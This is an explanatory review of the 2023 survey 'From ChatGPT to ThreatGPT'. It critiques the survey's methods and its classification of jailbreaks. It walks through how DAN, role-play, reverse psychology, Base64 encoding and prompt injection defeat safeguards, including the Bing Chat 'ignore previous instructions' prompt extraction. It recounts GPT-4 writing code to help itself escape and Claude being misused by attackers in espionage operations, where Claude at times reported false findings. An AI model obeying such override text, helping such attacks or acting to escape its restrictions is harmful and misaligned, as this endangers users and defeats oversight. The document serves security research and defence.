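# The 2023 survey "From ChatGPT to ThreatGPT" on generative AI and cybersecurity

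## What is the survey, and how was it made?

*From ChatGPT to ThreatGPT* surveys how generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, affects cybersecurity and privacy. Gupta, Akiri and three colleagues at Tennessee Tech University wrote it in the first half of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. They collected ways of getting around ChatGPT's restrictions, then tried it out as a tool for attackers and defenders.

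OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It passed a million users within five days, according to *Chatbots to ChatGPT in a Cybersecurity Space* (2023), an earlier review of much the same subject. By mid-2023, Gupta and colleagues put the number above 100 million. ChatGPT uses a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. After this training alone, a model will continue almost any text, harmful or not, so OpenAI trained ChatGPT's model further.

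*Chatbots to ChatGPT in a Cybersecurity Space* describes three steps in that further training. First, forty contractors wrote good answers to prompts that real users had submitted, and OpenAI tuned its GPT-3 model on those examples. Labellers then ranked four to nine of the tuned model's answers to each prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model, the reward model, which scores answers roughly as a person would. Finally, the chatbot answered new prompts while an algorithm adjusted it to favour answers that scored well. In *Beyond the Safeguards*, Derner and Batistič (2023) count this kind of human feedback among the main protections against misuse, because people also label harmful replies by hand and the model learns to decline. Safety training is training of this kind that teaches a model to refuse requests its developer forbids.

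A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to make a model produce output its developer's rules forbid. Jailbreaks are possible because the model learns to refuse from examples, and a forbidden request in unfamiliar wording may not resemble any of them. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) similarly argued that OpenAI could not block every jailbreak with stricter rules, because natural language allows so many ways to word the same request.

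Prompt injection targets applications built on language models. Many companies build these by giving a model standing instructions and then feeding it text from users or outside sources. The model receives both as one stretch of text, so an attacker can insert text that the model follows in place of the application's instructions. For example, an assistant that summarises email might forward the whole inbox because a message it read contained an instruction to do so. Gupta and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for ordinary data. Researchers had not yet agreed on the terms in 2023. Liu and colleagues defined jailbreaking as a process that employs prompt injection, whereas Gupta and colleagues put the two under separate headings.

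### Authors, publication and plan

Maanak Gupta, the lead author, was then an assistant professor of computer science who worked on access control, malware analysis and the security of connected cars and farms. He is now an associate professor and associate chair at Tennessee Tech, where he directs the Applied and Basic Cyber Security laboratory. His four co-authors were students. CharanKumar Akiri was working towards a doctorate while employed at Reddit, after twelve years in the software industry. Kshitiz Aryal studied machine learning for malware analysis, Lopamudra Praharaj studied the security of smart farming, and Eli Parker was an undergraduate in his final years. None of the five biographies lists language models as a speciality. The team's background was in malware and applied machine learning, which fits the survey's emphasis.

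Aryal posted the preprint to arXiv, an open repository for research papers, on 3 July 2023. The journal *IEEE Access* published the survey on 1 August, according to Tennessee Tech's *Tech computer science professor wins Kinslow Engineering Research Award*. It appears on pages 80218 to 80245 of volume 11. The 29 days between preprint and publication is quick for a paper of that length.

After an introduction on the history of generative models, the preprint covers attacks on ChatGPT itself through jailbreaks, indirect questioning and prompt injection. It then covers cyber offence, where the authors ask the chatbot for phishing emails and malicious code, and cyber defence, where the chatbot reads server logs, reviews code and drafts incident reports. The remaining sections discuss social, legal and ethical questions, compare ChatGPT with Google's rival chatbot Bard, and list open challenges.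 Offence is the longest part by some way, at about nine of the 27 pages, compared with roughly four for defence.

The social and legal section mostly summarizes news from spring 2023. Gupta and colleagues report a data breach in March 2023 that exposed users' conversations to outsiders and put payment details at risk, including the last four digits of some users' credit cards. They report that Italy's regulator banned ChatGPT for failing to comply with the European Union's data protection law. The regulator objected to OpenAI's use of personal data for training, the lack of any age check for children under 13 and the chance that the chatbot would spread misleading claims about individuals. They also describe Samsung employees who pasted confidential company material into ChatGPT while writing or debugging code. They write, somewhat imprecisely, that the material became part of "ChatGPT's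 library", which suggests that the chatbot kept a store that other users could query. The more plausible worry is that OpenAI might train later models on the material. Derner and Batistič cite OpenAI's statement that it used ordinary chat data to improve its services after removing identifying details. The rest of the section deals more briefly with social bias and with hallucination, in which a model produces fluent but false statements.

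### How the authors tested ChatGPT

The authors typed requests into ChatGPT by hand, mainly using the version that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They reworded requests it refused and included screenshots of the results in the paper. For the offence section, they chose attacks they described as among the "most common and easy to craft". Their trials with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, were fairly typical. They first used DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a family of jailbreaks that instruct the model to act as a version of itself without rules. They then asked it to describe a known ransomware attack and, after that, to write code. If it refused, they told it to stay in the role or asked for one feature at a time.

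A screenshot shows that an output was possible, but not how likely it was. The authors used no fixed set of requests, kept no count of attempts and calculated no success rate, so a screenshot might record the first try or the fiftieth. They do report some failures. One request produced only empty outlines of functions, and they concede that much of the code resembled pseudocode (a sketch of a program that will not run). They also write that ChatGPT produced inputs with "a higher success rate" against web application firewalls (filters that block suspicious traffic to a website), but they give neither the rate nor the number of trials.

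The problem with this informality is clearest in the comparison with Bard. The authors say there that ChatGPT consistently refused to generate attack payloads and responded to role-playing and jailbreaking with an error message. Yet in the offence section they print attack payloads and ransomware code that they obtained from ChatGPT with a jailbreak. OpenAI may have tightened the model between the two rounds, the authors may have worded their prompts differently, or the model's responses may have varied by chance. Neither passage dates its ChatGPT trials, so a reader cannot tell which explanation is right. The authors were evidently aware of the problem, since they do give a date for Bard, which they say had stopped producing code for ransomware and viruses by 27 June 2023.

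Some of the screenshots also come from other sources. The one showing a prompt injection against Microsoft's Bing Chat comes from a news story, which got it from the Stanford student who carried out the attack. In the defence section, examples of log analysis and script writing come from a website for database professionals. The source of one figure in that section is unclear, because its caption credits an article from a search-marketing site, while the text beside it begins "we asked".

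Testing prompts by hand was normal in early 2023, and it can be described precisely. Derner and Batistič also did this on a small scale, but they named the exact release they used (the ChatGPT version of 13 February 2023, with GPT-3.5, through the web page) and warned that a few manual experiments would not capture how real adversaries behave.

Liu and colleagues went much further. They collected 78 jailbreak prompts and wrote 40 forbidden questions, five for each of eight kinds of use that OpenAI's policy ruled out. They put every question to two models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, with every prompt, five times over:

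78 prompts × 40 questions × 5 rounds × 2 models = 31,200 queries

They then judged by hand whether each of the 31,200 answers broke the rules. They paid OpenAI $402.21 in fees for the whole test. So a university group could run a test and count the results two months before the Tennessee Tech preprint appeared, though reading that many answers takes a lot of work, and a survey this broad could hardly have done the same for every topic.

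### What the survey rests on

The preprint lists 66 references, and at least two documents appear twice. It cites nine of the references in its account of jailbreaks and indirect questioning. These include a wikiHow page, a file on the code-sharing site GitHub, articles from the cryptocurrency outlet AMBCrypto and the technology site Digital Trends, and Jailbreak Chat, a website where users shared prompts that worked. It cites five more in its account of prompt injection, which are stories from Hackaday and Ars Technica and blog posts by the security companies Cobalt, Netskope and Robust Intelligence. None of these 14 sources is an academic paper. The research papers in the list mostly cover other topics, such as the design of generative models, malware analysis and a hardware attack on computer memory.

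Citing such web pages is defensible, because hobbyists invented most of the early jailbreaks and traded them on forums, so anyone who wanted to describe them had to look there. Liu and colleagues took all 78 of their prompts from Jailbreak Chat, which Gupta and colleagues also cite. But Liu and colleagues treated the site as raw data. Three of them sorted the prompts independently, compared results and revised their categories before testing anything. Gupta and colleagues used web pages of this kind as authorities on how the attacks work.

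The Tennessee Tech list leaves out a relevant academic paper that Daniel Kang and colleagues posted in February 2023. The paper is about getting past ChatGPT's defences with techniques borrowed from software security, and Derner and Batistič discussed it in May as the closest work to their own.

### The claim to be first

At the end of their introduction, Gupta and colleagues say they knew of no formal scientific writing that gave a holistic view of generative AI's impact on security. Such claims were common that year. In May, Derner and Batistič had written that they knew of no publication focused specifically on ChatGPT's security. Their paper covered information gathering, malicious text, malicious code, personal data, fraudulent copies of ChatGPT and unethical content. They also tested ways around the safeguards and discussed remedies.

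*Chatbots to ChatGPT in a Cybersecurity Space*, from June, is even closer to the survey in structure. It covers the history of chatbots from ELIZA, an early language program, to GPT-4, lists attacks on chatbots in a table with a countermeasure for each, and includes phishing emails and malicious code produced by ChatGPT. It has much less on defence, offering little more than a list of possible uses. *From Text to MITRE Techniques*, a narrower study from May by Charan, Chunduri and colleagues (2023), had already compared how well ChatGPT and Bard write attack code.

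The survey's most serious rival, also from June 2023, is *Impacts and Risk of Generative AI Technology on Cyber Defense*, by Neupane, Fernandez and colleagues. They organised the whole subject around the Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin that divides an intrusion into stages, from reconnaissance to data theft. They identified five strategies that generative AI strengthens: evasion, adaptation and automation, polymorphism (malicious software or traffic that keeps changing form), deception, and misinformation. They then considered the stages at which an attacker could use each one. Evasion, for instance, may help an attacker scout a network, deliver a concealed payload, and install malware. The paper also classifies defences, including detection, deception of the attacker, and adversarial training, in which a defender trains a detection system on hostile examples.

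Neupane and colleagues also looked beyond chatbots. They drew on published experiments in which generative models produced network traffic or web addresses that detection systems misclassified, and they considered deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic video, audio or images. Their use of the kill chain has a practical advantage over the survey's arrangement. Gupta and colleagues sort offence mainly by product (a phishing email, a payload, a piece of ransomware), which shows a defender what might arrive. The kill chain also shows when it might arrive and what could interrupt it. However, Neupane and colleagues focus on what attackers do with generative models, not on jailbreaks of the models themselves. They also claimed priority, but only for the first in-depth study of such threats within the kill chain.

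The Tennessee Tech claim therefore holds only if "holistic" is read generously. The survey covers attacks on the chatbot, offence, defence, privacy law and a general comparison with Bard, and none of these papers covers them all. But formal work on most of these topics was already public, and at least one paper treated offence and defence together more systematically. Gupta and colleagues cite none of the five papers from May and June. Publication delays don't fully explain this, because the access dates in their reference list show that they were still consulting web pages on 28 June. They do cite one earlier academic study of the question, Glorin Sebastian's questionnaire on whether AI chatbots pose a cybersecurity risk, which Derner and Batistič describe as a survey of 259 people with a single test prompt.

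## How does the survey classify attacks on ChatGPT, and does the classification hold?

Gupta and colleagues sort attacks on ChatGPT into jailbreaks, reverse psychology, model escaping and prompt injection. The jailbreak methods they describe are DAN, SWITCH and character play. They took most of these names from hobbyists and journalists writing about ChatGPT in spring 2023. The names help a reader recognise a well-known attack, but they are less useful for deciding where a new prompt belongs or why it works.

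### The six attacks

With DAN, the user pastes long instructions for the rule-free role before the real question. The authors describe this as commanding the chatbot instead of asking it, and they think it works by overriding the "base data and settings" that the developers gave the model. That explanation is misleading because a prompt changes neither the training data nor the model's parameters (the numbers set during training). It only adds text that the model takes into account for the rest of the conversation, so ChatGPT could easily drop the role.

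In the SWITCH method, the user responds to a refusal by telling the model to behave in the opposite way to its first answer. The authors attribute the method's success to the model's ability to simulate different personas, but warn that it does not always work. They give no example, and their only source is an AMBCrypto article on four ways to jailbreak ChatGPT.

Character play gives the model a role in which a forbidden answer seems natural. The authors call it arguably the most popular method. In their example, ChatGPT refuses a direct request for ways to bypass a web application firewall, then supplies them when the user asks it to answer as a grandmother. They also mention Developer Mode, which tells the model it is running in an unrestricted mode, and AIM ("Always Intelligent and Machiavellian"), which casts it as an amoral adviser.

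Reverse psychology means asking for forbidden information indirectly. For instance, a user might make a false claim and learn the facts when the chatbot corrects it. The authors attribute this to the model's tendency to correct inaccuracies. In their example, from an April 2023 news item, ChatGPT refused to list websites that offer pirated films, then listed them once the user turned the question around.

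The survey uses the term "model escaping" for cases where a model appears to plan a way out of its restrictions. It bases this category on one conversation, which Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford University, described on Twitter in March 2023. Kosinski asked GPT-4 whether it needed help escaping. GPT-4 requested its own documentation and, within about 30 minutes, wrote a program for him to run on his computer. The first version failed, and GPT-4 corrected it. The program included a message explaining the situation to a new copy of the model. Once connected, that copy tried to search Google for how a person trapped inside a computer could return to the real world. Kosinski then stopped the experiment.

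The main example of prompt injection is Stanford student Kevin Liu's attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat. He told the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and write out the text that came before his message. It revealed Microsoft's hidden instructions, which included the chatbot's internal codename and an order to keep that codename secret. A second example, from the security company Robust Intelligence, uses text taken from a video to make a model spread misinformation.

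### Where the headings overlap

DAN is a character, so it could just as well go under character play. SWITCH also comes close to character play, since the authors attribute it to the model's ability to simulate personas. The overlap does little harm in an introductory catalogue, but anyone counting how often character play succeeds would have to decide whether to include DAN, and the authors give no rule for that.

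Gupta and colleagues list reverse psychology separately from jailbreaking but do not say why. They define jailbreaking as using particular prompts to make ChatGPT show results that OpenAI's policy restricts, and their film piracy example of reverse psychology fits that definition.

Model escaping does not belong in the list. The other entries describe ways a user can obtain a forbidden answer or expose hidden instructions. In Kosinski's account, one model wrote code after he suggested escape to it, and he had to run the code himself. He mentions no refusal that he had to overcome. Even so, the authors later count model escaping among the ways users can manipulate language models.

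### Sorting by pattern

Liu and colleagues had published a more careful classification in May 2023. They sorted 78 prompts into ten patterns and grouped the patterns into three types. Pretending, such as role-play, changes the setting of the conversation but keeps the question. Attention shifting turns the question into another task, such as translating a passage or predicting a program's output. In privilege escalation, the user claims a higher level of access, for example by telling the model it is in administrator mode.

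A prompt can belong to several types at once, which deals with the survey's problem of overlap. Pretending appears in 76 of the 78 prompts (97.44%), privilege escalation in 14 (17.96%) and attention shifting in 5 (6.41%), which means many prompts combine types. But because pretending covers nearly all the prompts, it does not separate them very well. The collection may also be skewed, because all the prompts came from one website.

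*From ChatGPT to ThreatGPT* treats Developer Mode as the most common kind of character play, whereas Liu and colleagues list a short version of it as privilege escalation and as one of only two prompts that involve no pretending. A later taxonomy, *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), also classifies such claims of special access as privilege escalation. Both placements are reasonable because some versions of the prompt describe a character at length and others only announce a mode.

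A single name can also cover prompts that change over time. When Liu and colleagues compared versions of DAN, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 attempts and DAN 9.0 in all 200. They attribute the difference to OpenAI having learned to block the older wording. Saying that "DAN works" therefore means little without the prompt version and test date.

Their overall results show that the models' defences were weak that spring. By their counts, jailbreaks succeeded 87% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 75% on GPT-4. Their text gives 87.2% for GPT-4, but their table shows that figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two of the eight categories, political campaigning and government decisions, inflate both rates because the models answered every question in them even without a jailbreak. Without those categories, the rates are about 83% and 66%.

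### Sorting by cause

*Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. It appeared in July 2023, the same month as the Tennessee Tech preprint.

One explanation for why jailbreaks work is called competing objectives. A developer trains the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak sets these aims against each other. For instance, a user can demand that the reply open with an enthusiastic phrase. The model complies because the demand looks harmless, and then tends to answer the harmful request because refusals rarely follow such openings in its training text.

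The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does, so it can follow some requests that it was never trained to refuse. GPT-4 could read Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, but its safety training probably contained few harmful requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, and labelled the answers by hand. The enthusiastic opening worked on GPT-4 for 22% of the requests. When they replaced it with a plain greeting, the rate fell to 6%, so the particular words mattered. Base64 worked on GPT-4 for 34% of the requests but on GPT-3.5 Turbo for only 3%, mostly because the less capable model could not make sense of the encoded text.

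The table below places the survey's classes under these two causes. Wei and colleagues themselves discuss DAN, Developer Mode and AIM, and the other placements are based on their definitions.

| Survey's class | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | Yes. Detailed instructions pull towards playing the part, and the reply must open with the character's name. | Perhaps, while the wording is new |
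| SWITCH | Yes. An order to reverse the first answer conflicts with the refusal. | Perhaps, if safety training has few such orders |
| Character play | Yes. Staying in the role conflicts with refusing. | Perhaps, for an unusual role such as the grandmother |
| Reverse psychology | Yes. Correcting or warning the user looks helpful. | Yes, if safety training covers mainly direct requests |
| Model escaping | No. The account includes no refusal to overcome. | No |
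| Prompt injection (Bing Chat) | Not in this sense. The user's instructions conflict with Microsoft's, and not with safety training. | No |

The table shows why the survey's three jailbreak methods resemble one another. They all use the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, so blocking one wording leaves the conflict in place. The causes also suggest attacks that the survey's names do not cover. Writing a request in Base64 involves no character and no reversed question, but someone who started from mismatched generalisation might well think of trying it. Wei and colleagues combined techniques based on both causes, and their strongest combination worked for 94% of the requests on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model.

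As a defence, Gupta and colleagues suggest training a model to recognise and reject these methods of manipulation. Anthropic seems to have done something similar with Claude v1.3. AIM worked for 75% of the requests on GPT-4 and none on Claude, although a variant of Developer Mode worked for 9% on Claude. Claude even refused a harmless request framed as one of these role-plays, which suggests that it had learned to reject the format. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks succeeded on Claude.

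The two causes are still a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training of GPT-4 or Claude and could only infer the causes from the models' answers. The causes also overlap, as reverse psychology shows. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) classes a harmful request disguised as an educational question under competing objectives, but the disguise may also take the request outside what safety training covered, which is mismatched generalisation. More recent work keeps both causes and tries to refine them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for example, tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model can resist individually.

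### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

The survey's comparison with SQL injection describes the attack fairly, but it is a poor guide to the remedy.

Suppose a website looks up customers by surname, and a carelessly written program pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. If the visitor types part of a command instead of a surname, the database will run it. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program fixes the command in advance with a placeholder for the surname and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text only as a value to look up. If someone types a command, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname and finds no match.

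David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the NCSC post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a language model does not distinguish commands from other content in its input. It only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of that input. The post gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow the instruction.

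Developers can label outside text as data or train the model to prioritise their own instructions. David C argues that such measures only make attacks less likely to succeed, whereas parameterised queries rule out SQL injection. The post therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. If the model may always be open to such tricks, it is safer to limit what it can do. For instance, a model that reads email from strangers should have no more access than the strangers have.

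The comparison was common. The security company Malwarebytes recalled in *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) that the NCSC had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the SQL injection of the future.

Gupta and colleagues also came close to the NCSC's later argument. About fourteen pages after the section on prompt injection, in a passage on ChatGPT's growing role in business, they mention the mixing of instructions and data and compare it to the standard design of computers, in which programs and data share the same memory. They describe placing the data last and marking it as text the model should not treat as instructions, and they say that the value of such measures is still under study. But they do not connect any of this to the Bing Chat attack or to their SQL comparison.

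### Do hand-written jailbreaks still work?

The best-known role-play prompts of 2023 now fail almost completely on some commercial models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested three of these prompts with the 100 harmful requests in the public collection JBB-Behaviors. They tried each prompt five times per request and counted a success if any answer was judged harmful by the judge from HarmBench, a standard test suite for such attacks. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

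| Model | Plain request | DAN | Developer Mode | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Llama 3 | 16 | 57 | 59 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 33 | 64 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, plain requests work better than fixed personas. Luo and Han think this is probably because the models were safety-trained against such personas. But another hand-written template, which hides the request inside another structure, succeeded for 98% of the requests on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4. It had 36 tries per request instead of five, although plain requests with 36 tries succeeded for only 8% and 6%.

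Two older models, the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, show the effects of the same kind of training. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, used HarmBench's requests and automatic judge. From the June version to the November version, the success rate of human-written jailbreaks fell from 24.7% to 3.1%, while the rate for plain requests rose from 22.2% to 33.8%. OpenAI had apparently taught the model to recognize the jailbreaks without making it more cautious overall. On small versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek, human-written jailbreaks succeeded 31% to 42% of the time, but plain requests succeeded about as often.

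Tests on newer models give similar results. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judges found the answer harmful. Fixed templates were the weakest of the four kinds of attack against both models, behind one-shot persuasion, which succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5. Automated attacks are a more serious problem. In *aiXamine* (2026), where 100 means complete resistance, Google's Gemini 3 scored 94.9 against a set of known jailbreaks but 20 against PAIR, a method in which another model keeps rewriting the request until it works.

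Role-play still works against some models. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 49 models on the JBB-Behaviors requests and counted an attack as successful only if a judge model gave the answer the top score of ten. The role-play prompt AIM succeeded 15% of the time on average, the second-highest rate among the 19 attacks tested. However, these rates depend heavily on the choice of judge, and a simpler judge that only looked for refusal phrases gave much higher ones.

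The latest evidence also comes from models that anyone can download. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them with 264 requests and used a panel of model judges, calibrated against human ratings, to grade the answers. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% on average, and role-play and template prompts were among the most effective. The share rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models but fell for three of the five larger ones. Maple and colleagues keep their prompts secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot tell whether the successful role-plays include DAN and others from its time or only newer ones.

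## What did the survey show about attackers and defenders, and what has happened since?

In the survey's demonstrations, ChatGPT wrote fluent phishing emails but mostly incomplete malware. The few defensive tests went well. "From ChatGPT to ThreatGPT" has only one sentence, a conditional one, about models that carry out attacks by themselves. Such models have since become a central concern in reports from AI companies.

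### What ChatGPT wrote for attackers

Text was the easiest material to generate. Gupta and colleagues obtained a message that seems to come from someone at the victim's workplace, and an email styled like an online shop's, which reports a problem with a recent order and links to a login page. They argue that such messages would fool more people, but they report no test on readers.

They also used DAN to get SQL injection payloads for a MySQL database, and they obtained inputs meant to bypass a web application firewall. They concede that a firewall could easily detect these inputs in their plain form. They also think an attacker would need detailed information about the target and considerable technical knowledge to get useful payloads.

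The table lists what they got when they asked for malware and for attacks on computer hardware.

| Request | What ChatGPT produced | Shortfall the authors report |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry (ransomware) | A ransom note and a function to encrypt files across a network | Little more than an outline of the encryption process |
| NotPetya (destructive malware posing as ransomware) | Code to encrypt files and damage critical ones | None |
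| Ryuk (ransomware) | File encryption and a ransom note for an organisation | Mostly empty functions for the link to a second piece of malware |
| REvil (ransomware) | Named functions for the stages of a break-in | Only explanations inside them, until the authors asked for one function separately |
| Locky (ransomware) | Code to spread across a network | None |
| Adware | Text advertisements every five seconds | Only basic |
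| Spyware | Functions to record the screen, webcam and sound | Lacks the structure of a real attack |
| Trojan | A connection that sends a machine's output to the attacker | None |
| Meltdown and Spectre | Short fragments | Not the full code of either attack |
| ZombieLoad | A function to read leftover data from the processor | None |
| RowHammer | A loop over rows of memory | Sets a value to itself |

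The last three rows list ways of exploiting hardware flaws, though Gupta and colleagues call them viruses. One of them, RowHammer, corrupts data in memory chips rather than targeting the processor. The word "None" in the right-hand column is weak evidence that the code worked, because the authors do not describe running any of these programs against a test machine. They conclude that much of the code resembled pseudocode, but that even an outline could help an attacker understand how an attack is put together.

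The survey's boldest claims concern polymorphic malware, which keeps changing its own code. The authors describe asking ChatGPT for many variants of the same code, citing researchers at the security company CyberArk. They then propose malware that contacts ChatGPT while running and requests new malicious modules. Such a program would carry little suspicious code for an antivirus scanner to find. The authors credit it with "formidable detection resistance" but give no results from any antivirus product.

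### A stricter test of the code

Charan and colleagues had already run a more demanding test in May 2023. They took the ten most prevalent techniques of 2022 from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour. The security company Picus had ranked the techniques by analysing 507,912 malicious files. The most common, running commands through a computer's own scripting tools, appeared in 31% of the files. Others included stealing stored passwords and encrypting a victim's data. The study's sample was therefore based on what attackers actually did, whereas the Tennessee Tech team chose attacks that were well known and easy to craft.

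Charan and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Bard for code and ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. The first versions contained errors, so the researchers pasted the error messages back into the chatbot until the code ran. This matters for the survey's main reservation about its results, because a user who cannot repair faulty code may be able to have the chatbot repair it.

Running without errors is weak evidence that a program works. Bard's script for copying passwords from memory, as printed in the paper, reports success even if its commands fail. Charan and colleagues also do not count how many requests the chatbots refused or how many repairs each program needed.

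### Did ChatGPT refuse or comply?

The authors print code they obtained from ChatGPT with the DAN jailbreak, but in their comparison with Bard they report that ChatGPT refused such requests even with a jailbreak. A model update could explain the discrepancy, as Bard's behaviour also changed during their testing, by 27 June 2023.

The refusals may come from a later round of tests, since the reference list shows that the authors consulted their sources on ransomware between 26 May and 14 June, and several sources for the comparison on 26 June. But these dates only show when the authors read web pages, not when they typed their prompts.

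Other details make a lasting change less likely. In the same passage, the authors call Bard's code for two hardware attacks much simpler than what "a jailbroken ChatGPT might generate", so they evidently still thought a jailbreak was possible. The "error message" they quote from ChatGPT in response to their jailbreak attempts is an ordinary polite refusal. In later tests by Wu and colleagues, human-written jailbreaks still worked on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo about one time in four. Such a model could easily produce both the screenshots and the refusals.

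The results of the comparison may also depend on whether the authors used the website or OpenAI's API, the interface for programmers. They found that the website's content filter blocked some requests that went through on the API, but they don't say which one they used.

Gupta and colleagues found that Bard sometimes supplied attack code on a plain request, but Charan and colleagues found Bard stricter than ChatGPT and had to work harder to get past its refusals. The two teams tested the same products within a few months of each other and disagreed about which was safer, so neither ranking is a reliable guide.

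### Which defensive uses did the authors test?

The comparison with Bard also contains the survey's two clearest defensive tests. In the first, the authors planted an SQL injection flaw in a short piece of web code. Both chatbots found it, explained it and proposed a fix, and the authors report that the fixes worked. ChatGPT proposed a parameterised query, the standard remedy. The test was easy, though, because it involved a textbook flaw in a few lines of code, whereas a real reviewer may have to search many thousands of lines.

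The second test used server logs that contained traces of two kinds of attack, path traversal and SQL injection. In path traversal, an attacker tries to reach files outside the folders that a website is meant to serve. Both chatbots detected it, even in encoded form. ChatGPT also found every type of SQL injection present, while Bard found only those that use the UNION command to add the attacker's query to the website's own. Bard suggested remedies immediately, and ChatGPT did so when asked. The authors do not give the size of the logs or say how often either chatbot flagged harmless traffic. Many false alarms would add to the workload that the authors hope to reduce.

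Most of the other defensive uses are illustrations or predictions. The authors write that GPT-4 "would detect" a memory error in two lines of C++, that it "can be trained" to advise staff during an intrusion, and that it "could recognize" a program that copies itself into other files as a virus. They print sample answers, but their wording doesn't make clear whether GPT-4 wrote them. They also list uses in threat intelligence (gathering and analysing information about possible attackers) but give no example.

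"From ChatGPT to ThreatGPT" describes one real product, XSOAR from the security company Palo Alto Networks, which adds ChatGPT's analysis to reports of security incidents. The survey says it increased user satisfaction, but cites only the company's own blog for this.

### Malware that calls a language model

The survey's idea of malware that queries a model while running became real within two years. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, describes several examples. PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, is the closest to the survey's proposal. It queries Google's Gemini model for new code to help it evade antivirus software, and one version prompts Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour. But its developer had switched off the self-updating function in the samples Google examined, and Google judged that the malware could not yet compromise a device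 or network.

APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. Google calls this its first observation of malware that queries a language model in live operations. PROMPTSTEAL gets commands for collecting documents and system information from an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and runs them without checking them. This confirms the survey's forecast that malware would fetch its instructions from a model as text. PROMPTSTEAL isn't evidence for the claim about evasion, because it doesn't use the model to disguise itself.

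Malware of this kind depends on access to someone else's model, a weakness that Gupta and colleagues do not discuss. Google, for example, disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX. Attackers have begun to plan for this. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends Gemini a description of the screen and performs the taps and swipes it receives in return. Its operators can replace its Gemini access keys remotely.

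Changing malware before deployment may be the more effective approach so far. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used its model Claude to maintain the operation's tools. AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out a series of steps) checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", capable attackers could now get past new detections faster than defenders can write them.

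### From writing code to running attacks

Gupta and colleagues warned that models could pose a substantial threat if people programmed them to find vulnerabilities, plan how to exploit them and carry out the plan. Their closest example was PentestGPT, a program that guides a human security tester and could handle practice problems of easy to medium difficulty. They did not foresee how much of a real operation AI agents would soon carry out.

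Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the clearest early case. A group that Anthropic identified as Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

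Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this estimate on activity patterns on its own platform, where it could see only the group's use of Claude. Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers down. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

The group got past Claude's safety training in two ways that Gupta and colleagues had used on a small scale in the survey. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies, a form of character play. Their software also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Gupta and colleagues had similarly asked for ransomware one feature at a time, but they did not include this approach in their classification.

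According to Anthropic, state services, criminals and individuals were all using similar methods by September 2026. In one criminal operation, AI agents did nearly all the work, and the attackers copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic selected its cases because they were notable, so they do not show typical misuse.

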